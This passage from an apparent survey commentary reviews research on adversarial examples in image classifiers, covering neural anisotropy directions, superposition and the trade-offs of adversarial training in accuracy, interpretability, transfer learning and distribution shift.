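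Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that adversarial training also works by hiding some features from the network. Once perturbations make a feature unreliable in the training data, the network stops using it, and the decision boundary moves farther from the data in that direction. Changing a few images is enough to move the boundary locally. They replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions, kept the correct labels and trained a ResNet-18 a little further. Its test accuracy stayed at 90%. Around those 100 images, the boundary moved much farther away in the direction of the original perturbation, while around 1,000 unmodified images it changed much less.

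This is a plausible account of why such small perturbations have such large effects, but it doesn't predict which features will vanish or explain why low-frequency perturbations should hide high-frequency features on CIFAR-10.

### Preferences built into the architecture

The data can't be the only influence on what a network learns. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trained common convolutional networks on 32-by-32 images that each contained one faint wave pattern, added for one label and subtracted for the other, with strong noise in every other direction. A flat boundary separates these classes perfectly, so the task should have been easy. With 10,000 training images, large networks such as DenseNet fitted the training set almost perfectly but did well on new images only for some wave frequencies, while logistic regression, one of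 the simplest classifiers, did better.

Much of this bias came from pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring values. For example, averaging pairs of pixels turns alternating light and dark pixels into uniform grey. More generally, shrinking by a factor of S folds S frequencies onto one, so noise from the others can hide the signal. In a simplified linear model, pooling can also slow training in some directions even when no information is lost. Removing the pooling layers raised test accuracy and made it about equal across frequencies. Overfitting by oversized networks can't fully explain the bias, since removing pooling increases a network's capacity.

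Neural anisotropy directions, or NADs, are a complete set of perpendicular directions in input space, ranked by how readily an architecture separates data along them. Finding them by training a network for every direction would take far too long, so the authors compute them from untrained networks. They draw random starting weights many times, calculate the gradient *g* of the network's output with respect to the input, and form the matrix

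C = average of g gᵀ over the random weights

The eigenvectors of C, ordered from largest to smallest eigenvalue, approximate the NADs. To tell apart two images that differ by a small step *v*, a network needs a large slope v·g. The average of (v·g)² is vᵀCv, so the share of random networks in which (v·g)² reaches a threshold η is at most vᵀCv/η. If vᵀCv is 0.01 and η is 1, at most 1% of random networks have the required slope. In experiments that repeated the easy task with the label pattern along successive NADs, accuracy fell steadily for later NADs.

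They then planted a faint pattern in every CIFAR-10 training image that revealed the image's label. The pattern lay along two neighbouring NADs and was enough to classify the whole training set. When the pattern was at the start of the ranking, a ResNet-18 did very badly on clean test images because it had learned the pattern and ignored most real features. When the pattern was at the end, the network generalised almost perfectly. The authors suggest that training finds the solution that uses the earliest NADs able to separate the data.

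In another test, they reversed the order of every CIFAR-10 image's coefficients in the NAD basis, which loses no information. Networks still fitted the training set but did much worse on test images. This is weaker evidence for the ranking, because almost any rotation that scrambles neighbouring pixels would probably hurt a convolutional network.

NADs partly explain why training favours some solutions over others. They don't explain a preference for non-robust features, because the architecture determines how directions are ranked, while the data determines whether the features along a given direction are fragile. The survey still lists this preference as a wide open question. The authors also warn that their results mostly concern separable data without label errors.

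The calculation uses random weights, and training may not preserve the directions it finds. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, report that Movahedi and colleagues (2025) proposed a hypothesis under which NADs roughly persist through training. Floros and colleagues extend the idea to image generators that start from noise and remove it in steps. Such a network outputs a vector F that points towards more likely images, and they use the eigenvectors of the average of F Fᵀ as the directions. These networks model data best along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which reverses the order for NADs. An image's likelihood changes little between realistic images and sharply away from them, so outputs are small along the directions in which the network is best suited to modelling variation in the data.

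### Adversarial examples that use no shared feature

The survey's thesis would be wrong for any adversarial example that is just a flaw in one trained network. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed such examples, which fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. A network trained on them with their target labels didn't generalise. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that vulnerability can have causes other than useful non-robust features, but replied that these features are enough for it to persist.

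Crawford and colleagues called these examples "adversarial bugs" and measured how common they are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and compared the copies' average output on the original and perturbed images. If the output hardly changes, the perturbation has exploited a peculiarity of the attacked network. If it changes as much as it does between clean images of different classes, the perturbation has altered features that all the copies use.

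On this scale, 1 is a full change of class. When attacks on CIFAR-10 images could change each pixel by up to 1 out of 255, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at a limit of 3 and 0.2% at a limit of 8. Bugs therefore seem to need smaller perturbations, while stronger attacks mostly alter shared features.

When the authors repeated the relabelling experiment with examples designed not to transfer, accuracy on clean images was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with a fixed rule, about the same as guessing. Only 3.9% of these examples kept their target label after the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, compared with 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples.

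This supports the survey's claim for the larger perturbations but limits it for the smallest ones. The survey's geometric measure uses the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so some of those distances may reflect quirks of a single network. The four copies also share an architecture, so a pattern that fools them all could come from a bias of that architecture rather than from the data. The relabelling results make this less likely, since the patterns also have to work on clean images.

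Different training methods reduce the two weaknesses. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low under small changes to the weights, cut the share of bugs at 1 out of 255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average L2 perturbation needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

### Superposition as a cause

Two other papers look for the cause inside the network. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. The overlap usually does little harm because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising each of those by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5.

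In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet-18 they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, and found that the activity of adversarially trained networks was easier to rebuild. They take this as a sign of less superposition. The result also fits the non-robust feature account, since a network that has stopped using some features has fewer to store.

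Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because perturbations contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful on clean images. They don't test this explanation.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used the weights of a small linear network to predict which perturbation would be most effective at turning class *j* into class *k*. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

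They also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different seeds arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the features made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. This suggests that superposition could produce both Crawford and colleagues' bugs and their feature-based examples, depending on how much the data determine the arrangement.

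The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer for CIFAR-10. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, interference between classes predicted the structure of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded, so something other than interference in that layer must have caused most of the vulnerability. They say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but that they haven't shown it to be necessary.

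Both papers agree with the survey that adversarial examples reflect how a network works, but disagree that fragility belongs to certain patterns in the data. On Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether the direction that represents it inside the network interferes with the directions that decide the label. If so, adversarial training would have to change how a network stores its features as well as filter out the fragile ones.

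## What robust networks are useful for besides security

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that robust networks are easier to interpret than standard ones, adapt better to new tasks and perform better under some changes in the data. However, robust networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary images.

### Does robustness have to lower accuracy?

For some data, making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved with a toy problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. For example, suppose each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals *y* 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with mean 0.03*y* and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of them all has mean 0.03*y* and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than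 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of that average from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, but reversing the strong feature would take a change of at least 1.

The strong feature misleads on 5% of examples. A classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four-fifths of those right, which it can only do by following the weak features. After the attack, an example whose strong feature is correct looks just like an example from the other class whose strong feature misleads. The classifier therefore gets at least four-fifths of these attacked examples wrong, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

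People recognise objects accurately without being fooled by adversarial perturbations, so a common objection is that robust features should be enough for high accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) object more directly in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classes in real image datasets, unlike those in the toy problem, don't seem to overlap. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, while attackers are usually allowed to change each pixel by at most 0.031. When classes are separated like this, a classifier that gives each image the label of the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate. It is also robust, because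 a perturbation smaller than half the gap between classes can't change its answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. But their classifier needs to know every image that could belong to each class, so the proof shows that a good classifier exists, not that it can be learned from a finite training set.

More data seems to help. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that the accuracy gap between robust and standard training shrinks as the training set grows, and that unlabelled data nearly closes it in a simple curve-fitting problem. The method, robust self-training, trains a standard model on the labelled data, uses it to label the extra data, and then trains a new model robustly on everything. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were very few training images,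 especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were more. The survey also mentions theoretical cases in which extra data hurts clean accuracy, mostly when ε is very large.

Bunzel (2026) measures how much accuracy robust models currently lose on clean images in *VanillaBench*, which compares 186 robust models with standard ones. The table shows the most robust model for each test. The last column gives the average loss across robust models, each compared with a standard model of the same or a similar architecture.

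| Dataset and attack limit | Clean | Attacked | Best standard model, clean | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The newest of these models dates from 2024, and about half of the architecture matches are approximate. Even so, both L-infinity figures for CIFAR-10 are well above the 87.3% and 44.0% of Madry and colleagues' WideResNet. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also reports methods that improve accuracy and robustness together. Early robust networks were evidently well short of any limit set by the data, which supports Yang and colleagues' view that training methods caused much of the loss of accuracy, but doesn't show that the remaining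 loss will disappear.

### When a robust network ignores too much

A network can also be too robust. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A network that resists every L2 perturbation up to that size must give the original, the noisy copy and the pineapple picture the same label. This excessive invariance makes it call the pineapple a goldfinch. A network that resists only smaller perturbations could recognise the pineapple, but it might also react to larger changes that people can't see.

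A better distance measure would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as the original classification task. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, comparing a new image with one labelled example of each class would always classify it correctly.

No ImageNet network comes close to resisting perturbations of size 19, so Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on handwritten digits. One of them edited 50 test digits by hand to look like other digits, changing no pixel by more than 40% of the range from black to white. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The researchers then tested a network proven to keep at least 87% test accuracy under any perturbation of that size. It agreed with the judges on only 12% of the edited digits. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the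 original labels still applied.

The standard network was wrong less often than an adversarially trained one. On computer-generated examples where perturbations limited to 0.3 had changed people's answers, the standard network agreed with people 33% of the time and the adversarially trained network 0%. Networks trained against larger perturbations agreed with people less often.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the dataset contains no such in-between digits. Some features in the dataset are also *too* robust. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset and survives perturbations of 0.4, but it has little to do with whether a shape is really an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the robust networks closer to people's judgements, but they still did worse than the standard network.

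Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found signs of the same problem beyond digits, on CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of 8/255, which is less than a tenth of 0.4. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their original labels. If that estimate is right, a network that scored 100% on this benchmark would be making mistakes that people don't.

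This also weakens the argument that relies on classes being separated. Yang and colleagues measured distances only between images in the datasets, but an image outside a dataset can be much closer to one inside it and still be labeled differently by people.

### Interpretability

A simple way to see what an image classifier responds to is to plot its input gradient as an image, with the most influential pixels brightest. For standard networks, the plot looks like noise. A robust network should produce a clearer one, because its training discourages it from using patterns that a tiny change to the image could reverse. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks followed edges and other visible features of the object.

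Researchers have attacked networks with perturbations far larger than those used in training. For ImageNet photographs, the perturbations had an L2 size of up to 40, compared with 1 in training. The adversarial examples for a robust network often looked like real members of another class, while those for a standard network still looked like noisy copies of the original. According to the survey, researchers have used the gradients of a single robust ResNet-50 to generate images and fill in missing parts of photographs, although the network was trained only to classify images.

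All of this depends on people finding selected pictures sensible. Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments "only exploratory". Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally tested whether robust networks match human perception, and they ask for large experiments with human subjects.

Bartoldson and colleagues describe a later study by Gaziv and colleagues (2023), which found that small L2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs can change people's answers too, especially when the perturbations are made by attacking a robust network. In earlier work, images made with standard networks fooled people only when people had little time to look. With robust networks, extra time may not help. This is better evidence than attractive gradients because it measures how people respond. It suggests that robust networks and people respond to some of the same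 changes, though the digit experiments show that they can disagree badly about others.

Even a convincing picture of a network's gradients may be an unreliable explanation of a particular decision. According to the survey, small perturbations can completely change the output of almost any method that highlights important pixels.

The survey also connects robustness to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved the loan at a higher income. Finding such a change is formally the same as finding an adversarial example, but with a different set of permitted changes. The two fields could therefore share algorithms. However, attacks designed for images won't carry over directly, because loan data mix numbers with categories and the models often have no usable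 gradient.

### Transfer learning

In transfer learning, engineers train a network on a task with a lot of data and reuse it for another with less. They can keep its internal features fixed and train only a simple classifier on top, or use its weights as a starting point and retrain the whole network.

Robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet, and less accurate ImageNet networks usually transfer worse. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested whether better features could make up for the lower accuracy. They trained four convolutional architectures at several levels of ε and transferred them to 12 image classification tasks. To keep the comparison fair, they chose the best ε with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another. The table shows results for half of the tasks.

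| Task | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Full retraining, standard | Full retraining, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

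With fixed features, the robust networks did better on all 12 tasks, by 5.2 points on average, but the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total gain. Full retraining reduced the average advantage to 0.8 points, which is still worthwhile, though perhaps not for someone who must first do the adversarial training. Robust networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects in photographs.

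The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for most other tasks. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best ε depends on how fine the differences between classes are. If two aircraft models differ only in a small detail, a network trained to ignore changes of that size can't tell them apart, which is another case of excessive invariance. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them for an ImageNet network makes every detail bigger. When the researchers shrank the images from all 12 tasks to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy on the other tasks varied with ε almost exactly as it did on CIFAR. Part of the large CIFAR gain may therefore come from the enlargement, because the blurry images contain little of the fine detail that a standard network relies on.

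Among networks trained at ε = 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better to CIFAR-10, and accuracy was more closely related to transfer than it was among standard networks. Robustness and accuracy seem to help separately, so a robust training method that lost less accuracy should also improve transfer. Robust networks transferred steadily better as they were made wider, while standard ones levelled off or got worse.

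Robustness can also transfer. According to the survey, a robust network retrained on a new task sometimes resists attacks about as well as a network trained adversarially on that task from scratch.

Salman and colleagues trained all their networks on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Engineers can now start from networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images, which are a much stronger baseline than a standard ResNet-50. The 2020 results don't show that robust training would still give an advantage over these networks.

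### Distribution shift

A network's accuracy under the worst perturbation in a permitted set is a lower bound on its accuracy under any other perturbation in that set. If a network classifies 60% of images correctly whatever an attacker does within an L2 limit, it will classify at least 60% correctly under any random noise within that limit. It will usually do far better, since random noise must be about √D times as large to have the same effect, where D is the number of input dimensions. But the bound doesn't apply to changes outside the set. Fog or an unusual camera angle can change an image by far more than any Lp limit used in training, and nobody has a good mathematical description of all the forms these changes can take.

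The survey reports mixed evidence on whether adversarial training helps networks handle other changes to images. Adversarially trained networks lose less accuracy than standard ones on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and snow, at five strengths. They also depend less on texture. But networks trained with a large ε do poorly on corrupted images, partly because they start from a lower clean accuracy. On some benchmarks of naturally shifted photographs, greater Lp robustness does not improve accuracy.

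Weak adversarial training has done better. The survey describes several methods that use mild attacks to improve performance on some shifted data, though the resulting networks are less resistant to strong attacks. *RobustART* (2021) tested a very small perturbation limit of 0.5/255. It raised clean accuracy for transformers and MLP-Mixers, two newer kinds of image network, but lowered it for convolutional ones. Ordinary adversarial training of a transformer with the best standard settings failed to converge, apparently because those settings already altered the images heavily.

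Training at larger scale is another way to make networks more robust to image corruptions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that ImageNet-C corruptions caused a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million images to misclassify 39.3% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million images without labels. More data alone was not enough, since the rate was 28.3% for the smallest DINOv2 model, trained on the same number of images, and 37.5% for one model trained on 22 billion examples. Still, a drop of nearly 30 points without adversarial training makes it harder to recommend adversarial training for this purpose alone.

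Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expected more from attacks that resemble natural changes, such as rotations, colour shifts and edits made by an image generator. These attacks are harder to compute because following the gradient works less well outside the Lp setting.

"Optimism in the Face of Adversity" also describes a way to make networks less confident about unfamiliar inputs. A standard network may assign a probability near 1 to some label even for an image of random pixels. Adversarial confidence enhanced training starts from such an image, searches nearby for the image on which the network is most confident, and trains the network to be less confident on it. This can help a system detect when its answer is unreliable, though it doesn't help classify shifted images.

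### Benchmarks and the cost of scale

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warn that judging robust networks only by their resistance to attacks could be counterproductive. They propose new benchmarks that also test transfer learning, interpretability and image generation. The transfer results support this proposal, since the best ε for most tasks was much smaller than the ε that gives the most resistance to attack.

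The field has adopted this proposal only in part. *RobustART* tested networks on several sets of corrupted and unusual images as well as on attacks. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit, includes tests on images with altered textures and on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions. These tests cover distribution shift but none of the three uses that the survey named. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) says that AutoAttack "has become the standard benchmark" for robustness. Bunzel's 2026 comparison uses it as the only measure of robustness and reports clean accuracy to show what is lost in exchange.

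Computation was also a practical concern. According to the survey, adversarial training was rare in language processing because large language models already took so much computation to train. Researchers who did use it usually perturbed the vectors that represent words.

Bartoldson and colleagues later calculated that training image classifiers against the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per step. Their best CIFAR-10 network used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. They estimated that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips, and concluded that progress will need better algorithms and architectures as well as more computation.

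That estimate is for ten classes of small images and doesn't translate directly to language models. More computing power alone would not solve the problem for those models, because adversarial training needs a defined set of perturbations to search, and jailbreaks have no equivalent of an Lp limit.
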